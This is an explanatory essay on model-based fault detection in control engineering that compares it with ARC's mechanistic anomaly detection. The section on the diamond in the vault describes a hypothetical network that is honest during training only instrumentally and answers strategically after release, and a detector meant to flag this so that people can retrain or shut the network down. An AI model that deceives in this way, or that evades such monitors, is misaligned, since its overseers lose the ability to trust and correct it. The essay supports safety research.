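# Model-based fault detection in control engineering as a precedent for monitoring the mechanisms of neural networks

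## What is model-based fault detection, and what is its counterpart in neural networks?

Model-based fault detection is a branch of control engineering that uses measurements alone to detect when a machine or industrial process is no longer working as it should. An engineer writes equations for the healthy system, gives them the same inputs as the real system, and compares their predictions with the sensor readings. If the two differ by more than noise and modelling error can account for, something has changed that the equations do not cover. *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Isermann, 2004) lists aircraft, trains, cars, power plants and chemical plants among the processes where such supervision matters most.

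Mechanistic anomaly detection is a much younger problem from AI safety research. It concerns neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from a very large number of numerical weights set by training. The goal is to determine whether the usual explanation of a network's behaviour still accounts for a particular output. Control engineers have worked on their version of this problem for more than fifty years, and their successes and failures might hold lessons for the newer one if the two problems are similar enough.

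### A tank of water

Control engineers call the physical system they control the *plant*. A simple example is a tank with one pipe leading in and another leading out. A valve on the inlet sets how much water enters, and a gauge measures the water level. The commanded inflow is the plant's *input*, written u, and the gauge reading is its *output*, written y. The valve is an *actuator*, a device that turns commands into physical action, and the gauge is a *sensor*. The *state*, written x, is the set of internal quantities that, together with the inputs, determine how the plant changes over time. The tank's state is just its water level, but describing an aircraft's state takes many quantities.

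Suppose the level normally stands at 100 cm and a tenth of the water runs out every minute. The inlet then has to supply 10 cm of water a minute to keep the level steady. These two values are the *operating point*, and it is convenient to measure everything as a deviation from them. At minute k,

x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + u(k),  y(k) = x(k).

The first equation means that nine tenths of any surplus is still there a minute later, plus whatever extra water has come in. The second means that a healthy gauge reports the true level. If the operator doubles the inflow, u becomes 10, and the gauge should read 10, 19 and 27.1 cm above normal over the next three minutes. (In a real tank the outflow goes roughly with the square root of the depth, so a linear equation like this one is only good near the operating point.)

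A *fault* is an unpermitted change in a sensor, an actuator or the plant itself. The gauge might read 5 cm too high, the valve might jam, or the tank might crack. Isermann separates additive faults, which add something to a signal as the gauge's offset does, from multiplicative faults, which change a parameter of the process. A half-blocked outlet is a multiplicative fault. The tank now loses perhaps 5% of its water a minute, so the 0.9 in the equation should be 0.95. Faults can appear abruptly, develop slowly, or come and go.

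Rain falling into an open tank also raises the level, but nothing has broken. Engineers call such an unmeasured influence a *disturbance*, and a good detector should not raise an alarm over it. Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems*, distinguish disturbances from noise. A disturbance typically has few components and a large effect on the output, so the detector has to cancel it out. Noise can enter in many places, but its effect is limited. They add that this distinction depends more on the problem than on the signals. The same seems true of the distinction between disturbances and faults, since the operator of a sealed drinking-water tank would want an alarm if rain got in.

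### Limits, duplicates and equations

The oldest way to supervise the tank is to set fixed limits on the reading, say 80 and 120 cm, and sound an alarm outside them. Isermann calls limit checks simple and reliable, but says they react only to a large sudden fault or to a gradual one that has gone on for a long time, and usually give little help in finding the cause. If a crack drains 5 cm of water a minute from the tank, the level falls 5, 9.5, 13.6, 17.2 and then 20.5 cm below normal, so the alarm sounds in the fifth minute. The equation predicts no change, so the reading already differs from the prediction by 5 cm after the first minute.

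Limit checks are even less effective under automatic control. Suppose a controller adjusts the inlet to hold the level at 100 cm. It compensates for the crack by letting in an extra 5 cm a minute, so the gauge stays at 100 and the limit alarm never sounds. The fault shows only in the combination of a higher inflow and an unchanged level. Isermann lists detecting faults inside such control loops among the things that limit checks cannot do.

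Another approach is to duplicate the hardware. If the tank has three gauges, a majority vote identifies the one that disagrees. *Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems Through Self-Reorganization* (Beard, 1971) explains this method for sensors in general. Sheikhi and colleagues note that hardware redundancy is still commonly recommended for safety-critical systems. However, it adds expense and weight, takes up space, and covers only the duplicated parts. A vote among three working gauges would not reveal a crack in the tank, because all three would show the same falling level.

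Three gyroscopes at right angles measure the full rotation of a spacecraft. A fourth mounted parallel to one of them can replace only that one, but Beard describes mounting it at a slant to all three, so that it can help replace any of them. This requires more computation, because no two gyroscopes then measure rotation about the same axis, and their readings can be related only through the geometry of their mounting.

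*Analytical redundancy* uses model equations, in place of duplicate hardware, to check one measured signal against others. In the tank, the present reading and the present inflow predict the next reading, so the valve command can be used to check the gauge even though the two measure different things. *Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection* (Chow, Lou and colleagues, 1984) treats all failure detection as a use of relations among measured variables. A pair of identical gauges obeys a simple relation, that the readings are equal, and the tank equation is a slightly more complex one. The paper also concludes that, because every model is somewhat wrong, detection is only as robust as the relations it relies on.

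A detector uses such a relation to compute a *residual* from the inputs and measurements. This signal stays near zero as long as the inputs and measurements are consistent with the model.

### Unusual and unexplained

A limit check tests whether a reading is within a fixed range, while a residual measures how far the reading is from the model's prediction. Either can indicate a fault or not, and all four combinations can occur. The table gives three minutes of readings for each combination, in centimetres from normal. The tank starts at its operating point, and the alarm limits are 20 cm above and below normal.

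| What happens | Commanded inflow | Gauge readings | Model's prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet running | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | usual, explained |
| The operator opens the valve | +10 | 10, 19, 27.1 | 10, 19, 27.1 | unusual, explained |
| The operator shuts the inlet, but the reading stays put | −10 | 0, 0, 0 | −10, −19, −27.1 | usual, unexplained |
| The tank wall splits | 0 | −25, −47.5, −67.8 | 0, 0, 0 | unusual, unexplained |

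The second and third rows matter most. In the second, the level rises above the upper limit, but nothing is wrong because the open valve explains the whole rise. In the third, the gauge shows a normal value, but the inlet is shut and the outlet is open, so the level should be falling. The steady reading needs some other explanation, perhaps a stuck gauge.

There is a geometric way to see this. Each minute supplies three numbers: the inflow, the reading, and the reading a minute later. Plot them as a point in space. Every point that the healthy tank can produce lies on the flat plane

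y(k+1) − 0.9y(k) − u(k) = 0,

whereas the alarm limits merely mark off a region around the origin. The surge leaves that region and stays on the plane. The frozen gauge sits near the middle of the region and off the plane, since the left-hand side comes to 10 instead of 0. Sheikhi and colleagues work through a nearly identical first-order example in continuous time. Their general name for the set of input and output histories that a fault-free model allows is the behavioural set, or the *healthy behaviour set*.

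A statistical outlier detector could do the same job to some extent if it had data on the inflow as well as the level. With enough records of normal running, it would learn that a shut inlet and a steady level do not go together. But if nobody had ever opened the valve that far before, the surge would be an outlier in the joint data too, and the detector would flag it. The equation can account for the surge without an earlier example, provided the equation still holds at that level. Whether a reading is "unusual" therefore depends on which signals are monitored and what has happened before, while whether it is "unexplained" depends on how good the model is, so the two checks can be wrong for different reasons.

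### Detecting, isolating and estimating

Sheikhi and colleagues divide fault diagnosis into *detection*, which establishes that a fault has occurred, *isolation*, which identifies where it is, and *estimation*, which works out its size and how it develops. Repair or compensation comes after that.

The tank shows why engineers can detect a fault without being able to tell which fault it is. In the third row of the table, the mismatch reveals a fault within a minute. But a frozen gauge on a draining tank produces the same flat reading as a healthy gauge on a tank whose inlet valve has jammed at its normal setting and ignored the command to close. Further commands to the valve would not help, because the reading would stay flat in both cases. A flow meter on the inlet pipe would distinguish the two faults, as would looking into the tank. Estimation requires still more, since for the crack, the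 engineer would have to attribute the mismatch to lost water before reading off a leak of 5 cm a minute.

### Origins of the method

Model-based fault detection has its roots in aerospace research. Beard's 1971 MIT thesis, written with NASA support, was about control systems that reorganise themselves after a component fails, which requires first identifying the failed component. For this he proposed the detection filter, a model that runs beside the plant and predicts the sensor readings of a plant without failures. An ordinary state estimator suppresses errors as far as possible, but Beard chose the filter's settings so that particular failures push the error in recognisable directions. Isermann credits these filters to Beard and to work by Jones in 1973. Willsky's *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1976), which had appeared as a NASA report in November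 1975, covered methods from failure-sensitive filters to statistical tests on a filter's prediction errors. The survey grew out of a study of reliable digital flight control, which Bueno, Chow and colleagues describe in *A Dual-Mode Generalized Likelihood Ratio Approach to Self-Reorganizing Digital Flight Control System*, with a simplified model of the F-8 aircraft as the test case. Chow's doctoral thesis, *A Failure Detection System Design Methodology* (1980), included residuals based on analytical redundancy. In *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems* (1984), Chow and Willsky split the task into generating residuals and making decisions from them. They generated the residuals from *parity relations*, equations that link inputs and outputs over a time window with the unknown state eliminated.

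### The diamond in the vault

In 2022 Paul Christiano, of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), posed a problem about neural networks that resembles the frozen gauge. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a vault with a diamond in it, some cameras, and a network that accurately predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting what a network internally represents about the world.) On some inputs the network predicts pictures of a diamond because the diamond will still be there, and on others because somebody will tamper with the cameras or replace the diamond with a fake. The vault's owner wants to distinguish these cases but can't do so from the predicted pictures, which are the same in both.

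Christiano's proposal is to start from situations where the diamond appears safe and really is safe, and to find out why the network predicts a safe-looking diamond in those. Then, for a new input with the same prediction, one asks whether it comes about for that normal reason. Stated generally, the problem has these parts:

- a function f, which combines the network with some property of its output, such as whether it predicts that the diamond will appear safe;
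- a *trusted set* D of reference examples, on which f varies around its average for normal reasons;
- a new input x*, for which one wants to know how much of the gap between f(x*) and that average the normal reasons explain, and how much is due to something new.

Here, the "reason" for a network's behaviour means a mechanistic *explanation*, an account of how the weights and typical inputs give rise to that behaviour. It should be possible to explain the behaviour from these alone, because the weights determine what the network does once training is over. Christiano sets aside the other kind of reason, that the network predicts stable diamonds because its training rewarded accurate predictions and real diamonds are stable.

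Christiano tests the idea on a robber who swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, leaving the picture unchanged. Suppose the explanation for the picture is that the cameras keep picking up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. That explanation fails here, because the arrangement was not stable and the picture stayed the same because the robber engineered a matching object. It fails even if the replica is perfect down to the last atom. Diamonds normally keep their structure because small disturbances cannot dislodge the atoms, and swapping the diamond for a replica is a large disturbance. Christiano even suggests that if an action leaves the diamond on camera for the normal reason, one could plausibly define that action as not stealing the diamond.

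ARC contrasts this with ordinary anomaly detection, which picks out inputs that themselves look like outliers. A network might process an innocuous input abnormally or an outlier normally, which correspond to the third and second rows of the tank table, respectively. A less exotic example is a language model writing a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong. The text can be identical whether the model lacks the answer or has it and represents the character as ignorant.

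Christiano worries most directly about a network that gives honest answers during training only because honesty serves some other goal, and that starts to give strategic answers after its release. The same parts of the network may produce both kinds of answer. He hopes that the mechanism behind the variation in the answers will still differ, so that a detector could flag the change in time for people to shut the network down and retrain it.

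Both fields start from an account of normal operation and need no catalogue of everything that can go wrong. Both in effect subtract what that account explains and examine the remainder. Both also address cases where a visible signal, such as a steady gauge or a picture of a diamond, is reassuring but its cause is not. Control engineers already study deliberate interference as well. Sheikhi and colleagues count stealthy manipulation among the causes of faults, along with worn hardware.

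The two cases are not exactly alike, however. The frozen gauge is broken, whereas the network in the vault example correctly forecasts what the tampered cameras will show, but by a different route from its input than usual. The account of normal behavior also has a different source. An engineer can write the tank's in one line from what is known about flowing water. Every weight in a network can be inspected, but Christiano wrote that ARC did not yet have an adequate notion of what an explanation of those weights would be.

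## How is a residual computed from a model?

The tank's gauge measures its whole state, so one line of algebra turns the tank equation into a residual. Computing a residual is harder for most plants. An aircraft, for example, has states that no sensor measures, gusts of wind disturb it, and its exact state is unknown when the detector starts. Control engineers have several ways of computing a residual under these conditions, and for linear models these methods are closely related.

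### A model with faults in it

For a plant whose inputs and disturbances reach the sensors only through the state, the usual model is

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + E d(k) + F₁ f(k) + w(k),
y(k) = C x(k) + F₂ f(k) + v(k).

The matrix A describes how the state evolves by itself, B how the inputs act on it, and C how the sensors read it. The signal d is the disturbance, f the fault, w the noise in the plant and v the noise in the sensors. E, F₁ and F₂ describe where disturbances and faults enter. The engineer has to know these matrices, but not the signals d and f.

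In the tank, A is 0.9 and B and C are both 1. Suppose the valve lets in fₐ cm a minute more than commanded, the gauge reads fₛ cm too high, and rain adds d cm a minute. Without noise,

x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + u(k) + fₐ(k) + d(k),  y(k) = x(k) + fₛ(k).

Because f can vary over time in any way, this form covers most malfunctions. *Robust Residual Generation for Model-Based Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems* (Chen, 1995) treats a sensor stuck at zero as having a fault equal and opposite to the true value, which describes the frozen gauge. A leak adds a negative term to the first equation, and a half-blocked outlet adds 5 + 0.05x(k), the water that the blockage holds back.

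In the noise-free case, Sheikhi and colleagues require a residual to be zero while there is no fault and not to stay at zero when there is one. Both conditions must hold for every input and every disturbance. The engineer cannot cancel the effect of noise as they can that of a disturbance, but can limit it.

The input u is the command that the actuator receives, so, as Chen explains, the detector needs no model of the controller even when the plant runs under automatic control. In the cracked tank, the controller holds the gauge at 0 with a command of +5, and y(k+1) − 0.9y(k) − u(k) equals −5, which is the leak. If the engineer had recorded only the level the controller was aiming for, the model would have to include the controller, and its prediction would match the gauge despite the crack.

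### From simulation to observer

The simplest way to compute a residual is to simulate the plant with its actual inputs and subtract the model's output from the measurement. However, an error in the simulation's starting state can make the residual nonzero even when the plant has no fault. If the simulated tank starts 10 cm too high, the residual starts at −10 cm and is still −5.9 cm five minutes later. In a tank without an outlet, the error would never shrink. In an unstable plant, such as a pendulum balanced upside down, it would grow even while a controller kept the real pendulum upright.

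An *observer* runs the model beside the plant and corrects its estimate of the state from the measurements. With x̂ for the estimate, each time step goes as follows:

1. Predict the reading: ŷ(k) = C x̂(k).
2. Subtract it from the real one: r(k) = y(k) − ŷ(k).
3. Predict the next state and correct it: x̂(k+1) = A x̂(k) + B u(k) + L r(k).

The matrix L, the *gain*, sets how strongly a mismatch corrects the estimate, and the mismatch r itself is the residual. To find out what r responds to, subtract the estimate from the true state. The error e = x − x̂ obeys

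e(k+1) = (A − LC) e(k) + E d(k) + (F₁ − L F₂) f(k) + w(k) − L v(k),
r(k) = C e(k) + F₂ f(k) + v(k).

The input u cancels out, so the operator's actions do not affect the residual. With a suitable L, repeated multiplication by A − LC shrinks the starting error toward zero. An engineer can usually find such an L even when the plant itself is unstable. The disturbance still affects the residual, so this residual meets only part of the first demand.

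For the tank without rain or noise, the equations become

e(k+1) = (0.9 − L) e(k) + fₐ − L fₛ,  r(k) = e(k) + fₛ.

Any L between −0.1 and 1.9 makes the starting error die away. With constant faults the error settles where e(k+1) = e(k), at (fₐ − L fₛ)/(0.1 + L), and adding fₛ gives the steady residual:

r = (fₐ + 0.1fₛ)/(0.1 + L).

The table compares three gains. A gain of 0 is the plain simulation. Each fault has size 0.5 and occurs alone. The table lists the residuals for the first four readings the fault affects, then the value at which the residuals settle.

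| Gain L | Starting error left after 5 minutes | Valve fault fₐ = 0.5 | Gauge bias fₛ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 0.5, 0.95, 1.36, 1.72 … 5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 … 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 3% | 0.5, 0.75, 0.88, 0.94 … 1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15 … 0.1 |
| 0.9 | none | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 … 0.5 | 0.5, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 … 0.05 |

A larger gain L removes the starting error sooner, but it also removes more of the fault's effect from the residual. Rain enters the tank exactly as the valve fault does, so a smaller gain increases the effects of both by the same factor. The effects of small errors in the model also grow by that factor.

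### Choosing the gain for a noisy plant

A more principled way to choose the gain L is to consider noise. A large L copies the gauge's noise into the estimate, while a small L lets the estimate drift from the real level when the inflow fluctuates. The *Kalman filter* is an observer whose gain minimises the variance of the estimation error, given the variances of the gauge noise and the inflow fluctuations.

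Call the variance of the inflow noise Q and that of the gauge noise R. Once the filter has been running for a while, the variance P of its prediction error satisfies

P = 0.81PR/(P + R) + Q,

and the gain is L = 0.9P/(P + R). If the two noises are equally large, L is about 0.54. If the gauge noise has ten times the standard deviation of the inflow noise, L drops to about 0.04 and the filter is nearly a simulation. With a perfect gauge L is 0.9, since there is then no reason to keep an old estimate when a new reading is available.

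In normal operation, the Kalman filter's residual, called the *innovation*, has mean zero and a known covariance, and successive values are uncorrelated. These properties make it convenient for statistical tests, an approach Chen traces to a 1971 proposal by Mehra and Peschon. The Kalman gain is the best gain for estimating the state of a healthy plant, but its design does not account for faults, whereas Beard designed his filter to detect particular failures.

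### Eliminating the state

A parity relation avoids estimating the state at all. Suppose the water from the tank runs into a second tank of the same size, which also loses a tenth of its water every minute, and only the second tank has a gauge. In deviations from normal,

x₁(k+1) = 0.9x₁(k) + u(k),
x₂(k+1) = 0.1x₁(k) + 0.9x₂(k),
y(k) = x₂(k).

Three successive readings of the gauge are then

y(k) = x₂(k),
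y(k+1) = 0.1x₁(k) + 0.9x₂(k),
y(k+2) = 0.18x₁(k) + 0.81x₂(k) + 0.1u(k).

There are three equations and only two unknown levels, so some combination of the equations must be free of both. Multiply the first by 0.81 and the second by −1.8, and add them to the third. Both levels cancel, leaving

y(k+2) − 1.8y(k+1) + 0.81y(k) − 0.1u(k) = 0.

The left-hand side is a residual. It checks the whole chain from the valve to the second gauge without requiring a measurement or estimate of the level in the first tank. If the valve lets in an excess fₐ, the residual becomes 0.1fₐ two minutes later.

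The general recipe is the same. Stack the readings from a window of s + 1 time steps into a long vector Y and the inputs into a vector U. Without faults, disturbances or noise,

Y = O x(k) + H U,

where x(k) is the unknown state at the start of the window, O is the stack of matrices C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAˢ, and H collects the effects of the inputs on later readings. Then find a row vector g with gO = 0 and compute

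r = g(Y − HU).

Mazzoleni's University of Bergamo lecture slides, *Fault diagnosis II*, show why a suitable g always exists. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, every square matrix satisfies its own characteristic equation, so for a plant with n states, Aⁿ is a weighted sum of lower powers of A. The last block of O is therefore a weighted sum of the blocks above it once the window holds n + 1 readings. With a single sensor, the coefficients of the characteristic polynomial can be used directly as g. For the two tanks, this polynomial is (z − 0.9)², which gives the weights 0.81, −1.8 and 1.

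In Mazzoleni's example, a sensor samples the speed of a direct-current motor a hundred times a second. The motor has two states, and the weights on the speed readings, from oldest to newest, are 0.00002943, −0.9852 and 1. The oldest reading has almost no effect because the motor's electrical response dies out in about a millisecond, well within one sampling interval, so the latest reading and the voltages almost completely determine the next speed.

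For the single tank, O consists of 1 and 0.9, g is (−0.9, 1), and the parity residual is the familiar expression

p(k+1) = y(k+1) − 0.9y(k) − u(k).

### Where a constant sensor bias goes

Putting the two faults into this expression gives

p(k+1) = fₐ(k) + fₛ(k+1) − 0.9fₛ(k),

which settles at fₐ + 0.1fₛ if the faults are constant. When a bias of 0.5 cm appears in the gauge, the first biased reading produces a residual of 0.5. From the next minute on, the biased reading also enters the prediction, and the residual falls to 0.05.

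Nine tenths of the bias has disappeared because a gauge that always reads 0.5 cm too high gives almost the same readings as a healthy gauge on a tank with 0.5 cm more water. The only difference is that the fuller tank would lose an extra 0.05 cm a minute and need that much more inflow to hold its level. The residual is this missing inflow. A tank with no outlet stays at any level without inflow, so a constant bias would give a residual of zero after the first minute. For the two tanks in a row, a constant bias of 0.5 gives a residual of 0.5, then −0.4, and 0.005 after that. The residual settles at 0.005 because the weights 1, −1.8 and 0.81 add up to 0.01.

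Chen found an extreme case when simulating a laboratory inverted pendulum with three sensors, giving each sensor the same fault in turn. For two of the sensors, the residual followed the shape of the fault closely. For the third, it responded when the fault began but returned to zero while the fault was still present, which an operator could misread as a recovery. No choice of gain for a full-state observer could prevent this, and parity relations over short windows behaved similarly. Chen got a satisfactory response by passing the residual through a filter that accumulates slow signals. But if the residual's steady response to a constant fault is exactly zero, it remains zero after any stable filter, so filtering can only delay the residual's return to zero.

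### One family of residuals

If L is 0.9 in the tank's observer, the old estimate cancels out of step 3, which becomes x̂(k+1) = 0.9y(k) + u(k). The observer's residual is then y(k+1) − 0.9y(k) − u(k), which is the same as the parity residual. This is why the last row of the table has the values 0.5 and 0.05. This is called a *deadbeat observer* because its starting error vanishes after a fixed number of steps instead of fading gradually.

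For any other gain, a little algebra gives

r(k+1) = p(k+1) + (0.9 − L) r(k).

The observer's residual is the current parity residual plus a fraction of the observer's previous residual. With L = 0.4, that fraction is one half. A bias of 0.5 then gives parity residuals of 0.5, 0.05, 0.05 and observer residuals of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, as shown in the middle row.

The same holds for linear plants in general. A parity relation is equivalent to a deadbeat observer, and as Chen explains, any other observer's residual is a filtered version of a deadbeat observer's. Gustafsson (2005), in *Residual generation for diagnosis of additive faults in linear systems*, shows that the Kalman filter's prediction errors over a window also reduce to parity residuals. *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals* (2026) gives one formula for all observer-based residuals,

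r = R(M̂y − N̂u),

in which M̂ and N̂ come from factoring the plant model and R is any stable filter. The engineer's freedom lies in R. It can smooth a residual, or amplify it at the frequencies where a fault is likely, but it cannot restore a fault's effect that the bracket has already cancelled.

The filter is still very important in practice, because unfiltered parity residuals are sensitive to noise. In the tank, gauge noise enters p twice, as v(k+1) − 0.9v(k), which makes the standard deviation of the noise in p about a third larger than in the gauge. Gauge noise of 0.5 cm produces noise of 0.67 cm in the residual, while a constant bias of 0.5 cm shifts the residual by only 0.05 cm, a thirteenth as much. Gustafsson simulated a motor with a voltage offset followed by an offset in the velocity sensor, and used two parity residuals, each designed to respond to one fault. Without noise,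 the residuals correctly identified the faults, but slight measurement noise, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 221, disturbed the residuals badly.

Designing a parity relation takes only linear algebra, but running one requires storing a window of past readings and inputs, while an observer only needs to store its latest estimate. Sheikhi and colleagues recommend designing the residual as a parity relation and implementing it as an observer, which Mazzoleni describes as common practice.

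The healthy behaviour set explains why so many methods lead to the same result. For the tank, this set was a plane in the space of inflow, reading and next reading. One can describe a plane by two directions that lie in it or by one direction perpendicular to it. Here the perpendicular direction is (−1, −0.9, 1). Multiplying these coordinates by the inflow, the reading and the next reading, respectively, and adding the products gives the parity residual.

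A longer record gives more checks. Ten readings and the nine inflows between them make nineteen numbers. In a healthy tank, the starting level and the nine inflows determine all nineteen, so the healthy set has ten dimensions and nine independent directions are perpendicular to it. These nine directions span the *null space*. Sheikhi and colleagues note that system identification, the branch of engineering that builds models from measurements, mostly describes the set by directions within it. The perpendicular directions are more convenient for fault detection because each one gives a residual directly. Observers, Kalman filters and parity relations are different ways of obtaining that null space.

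### Cancelling a disturbance

If the detector must ignore rain, the healthy set has to include every history that some amount of rain could produce. For one tank with one gauge, that means every possible history, because any reading can occur if the rain (or a negative disturbance, such as evaporation) can take any value. The plane of healthy histories then fills the whole space, leaving no perpendicular direction along which to compute a residual.

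More measurements can help. Put gauges on both tanks in the row and a lid on the second, so that rain falls only into the first. The equation for the second tank now gives

r(k+1) = y₂(k+1) − 0.9y₂(k) − 0.1y₁(k).

This residual stays at zero however hard it rains, because the first gauge measures the extra water before it flows into the second tank. It responds to a leak in the second tank and to a bias in either gauge, but not to a leak in the first tank or a faulty inlet valve. Those two faults change the first tank's level in the same way as rain, so cancelling the effect of rain also cancels theirs.

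An *unknown-input observer* does this in observer form. Instead of the whole state x, it follows a combination Tx, with the matrix T chosen so that TE = 0 and the disturbance drops out of the error equation. In the example, T picks out the second level, and the observer is

x̂₂(k+1) = 0.9x̂₂(k) + 0.1y₁(k) + L(y₂(k) − x̂₂(k)).

This observer uses the gauge reading y₁ in place of a model of the first tank. Engineers first designed such observers to estimate states despite inputs they could not measure, and later adapted them to fault diagnosis.

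If the disturbance reaches the sensors only through the state, an unknown-input observer for the full state exists under two conditions. First, rank(CE) = rank(E), which means that independent disturbances have independent immediate effects on the readings, so the observer can use measurements in place of the unknown disturbances. Second, the estimation error left after removing the disturbance can be made to decay to zero. Both conditions hold for the two tanks. They also hold for the single tank in the rain, but there T is zero, so the best estimate of the level is just the gauge reading and the residual is always zero. A useful residual therefore also needs a spare measurement. Gustafsson shows that if there are more sensors than disturbances, a long enough window always yields a parity residual that the disturbances don't affect. This does not guarantee detectability, which depends on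 whether the residual still responds to a given fault.

How much of the model remains in the residual after the cancellation depends on what the sensors measure. Mazzoleni wants a residual for the motor that is unaffected by changes in its load. A single speed sensor cannot provide this, so Mazzoleni adds a second speed sensor with a gain of 0.99. The computed weights on the two sensors are −0.99 and 1 at the oldest of three samples, −1.98 and 2 at the next, and −2.97 and 3 at the latest. Each pair gives a multiple of y₂ − 0.99y₁, and the weight on the voltage is zero, so none of the motor's equations remain in the residual. Since both sensors measure the same speed, the only relation between them that does not involve the load is that they should agree, which is plain hardware redundancy.

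The method requires E, so the engineer has to know where each disturbance enters. Modelling errors rarely fit this form. Chen wrote in 1995 that disturbance cancellation had not yet been fully shown to work on real problems, mainly because disturbances accounted for only a small part of the total uncertainty. He proposed representing modelling errors as extra disturbances and estimating a matrix E for them, which makes the cancellation approximate.

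### Residuals learned from recordings

Engineers do not always have equations for a plant, or may not want to derive them. The healthy set can then come from recordings. When the operator opened the valve by 10 cm a minute, the tank's gauge read 0, 10, 19 and 27.1. Each minute gives a triple of reading, inflow and next reading:

(0, 10, 10), (10, 10, 19), (19, 10, 27.1).

We can find the parity relation from these three minutes of data without using any physics. We need three weights, on the reading, the inflow and the next reading, that make the weighted sum zero in every case. If we set the weight on the next reading to 1, the first triple requires a weight of −1 on the inflow, and the second requires −0.9 on the reading. The third triple is consistent with both.

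This worked because the surge made the tank's readings vary enough. If the tank had been running steadily, the engineer would have recorded only (0, 0, 0), which fits any weights. A subtler problem arises if the operator has a habit, such as always lowering the inflow by 5 for every 10 cm of surplus. The recording then contains triples such as (10, −5, 4) and (4, −2, 1.6), which satisfy the tank equation but also satisfy u = −0.5y, a relation that describes the operator's habit. A residual built on that relation would raise an alarm when a new operator adjusted the inflow differently, even if the tank had no fault.

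The recorded inputs must vary enough to separate the plant's behaviour from such coincidences, a requirement called *persistency of excitation*. Willems's fundamental lemma then guarantees that, for a linear plant without noise or faults, combinations of the recorded windows reproduce every healthy history of that length. This includes histories far outside the recorded range, so the learned relation can account for a surge larger than any in its data, but only if the plant is still linear there.

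With noisy data no weights give exactly zero, and the engineer looks for those that leave the least scatter. Gustafsson compares four routes to a residual, which need less and less prior knowledge:

- Derive the parity relation from a known model.
- Estimate the matrices A, B, C and D from data and proceed as if they were known.
- Estimate the parity relation directly from data, using the methods of *subspace identification*.
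- Apply principal component analysis, a general statistical technique for finding the directions in which data vary most and least.

Principal component analysis requires knowing the number of states, but it does not require dividing the signals into inputs and outputs. Gustafsson gives this as a main reason for its popularity in chemical engineering, where a plant may have thousands of measured variables.

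Newer work mostly refines the direct estimates. *Distributionally Robust Fault Detection Trade-off Design with Prior Fault Information* (2024) uses a standard matrix factorisation to obtain its residual from past fault-free data when the plant's matrices are unknown. *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals* describes a recent proposal to project the inputs and outputs together onto the healthy set. The size of the resulting residual vector indicates a fault.

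Models and recordings can also be combined. When a plant has several valid parity relations, the engineer can choose how to weight them. Real plants are never exactly linear, so every relation produces a small residual even in healthy operation. Sheikhi and colleagues describe a method that keeps the model's relations but uses fault-free data, from the real plant or a detailed simulator, to find the weighting that makes the healthy residual smallest. Since a weighting of zero would otherwise be the best solution, a constraint keeps the response to faults from shrinking as well.

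All of this depends on the recordings being free of faults, so they play the same role as the trusted set in mechanistic anomaly detection. *Output behavior equivalence and simultaneous subspace identification of systems and faults* (2025) studies what happens when the data contain faults. Under fairly mild conditions on the fault signal, an identification method can still recover the plant's matrices. The exception is a fault that acts like linear feedback, adding something proportional to the plant's own state, because the identified model then includes the fault. A half-blocked outlet is such a fault. If the pipe was half blocked throughout the recording, the engineer gets a model of a tank that loses 5% of its water a minute, and the residual is zero for as long as the blockage lasts. If someone later clears the pipe when the level is 100 cm, the tank starts losing 5 cm a minute more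 than the model predicts, as it would if it had sprung a leak.

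## When is a residual large enough to raise an alarm?

Most of the examples so far had no noise and a perfect model, so any nonzero residual meant a fault. A real plant always produces some residual. Sheikhi and colleagues write the alarm rule as J(r) > J_th, where J reduces the residual to a single number, such as its size, and J_th is the threshold. To set J_th for a real plant, the engineer has to decide how many false alarms to accept and which faults to miss.

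### Why a healthy plant has a residual

The tank's residual is y(k+1) − 0.9y(k) − u(k), and it can differ from zero for at least four reasons when nothing is broken. The first is gauge noise. Noise of 0.5 cm gives the residual a standard deviation of 0.67 cm. The second is behaviour the model leaves out. If the inlet valve takes six seconds to respond, a command for an extra 10 cm a minute delivers only 9 cm in the first minute, and the residual is −1 cm for that minute. The third is nonlinearity. When the level is 20 cm above normal, the linear equation predicts an outflow of 12 cm a minute. If the real outflow is 11.6 cm, the residual stays at 0.4 cm as long as the level stays high. The fourth is wear. If limescale reduces the outflow by 5%, the residual at the normal level is a steady 0.5 cm.

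Sheikhi and colleagues group all of these under *model mismatch*, so the residual is the sum of the contributions from a fault and from mismatch. Averaging over many readings reduces the noise, but not the mismatch caused by a worn pipe.

### False alarms and missed alarms

Suppose the valve lets in 2 cm a minute too much, which shifts the tank's residual by three standard deviations. With the threshold at two standard deviations in either direction, Gaussian noise sets off a false alarm in 4.6% of healthy samples, and the test misses the fault in 16% of faulty ones. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations cuts false alarms to 0.27% of healthy samples, but the test then misses the fault in half of the faulty ones. Moving the threshold lowers one error rate only by raising the other, so the engineer needs a better residual or more samples to reduce both.

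Engineers seldom know the size of a fault in advance, so they often choose the smallest threshold that gives an acceptable rate of false alarms (Umsonst and Sandberg, 2021, *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems*).

With several residuals, the usual choice is the *chi-squared test*. The engineer estimates the covariance matrix Σ of the healthy residuals, rescales them to r̄ = Σ^(−1/2) r, and adds up their squares:

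J = r̄ᵀ r̄, with an alarm if J > J_th.

The rescaling gives every residual a variance of one and removes the correlations between them. If the healthy residuals are Gaussian with mean zero, J follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are residuals. For two residuals, Gustafsson derives a simple formula for the probability of a false alarm, which in terms of J_th is

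P = exp(−J_th/2).

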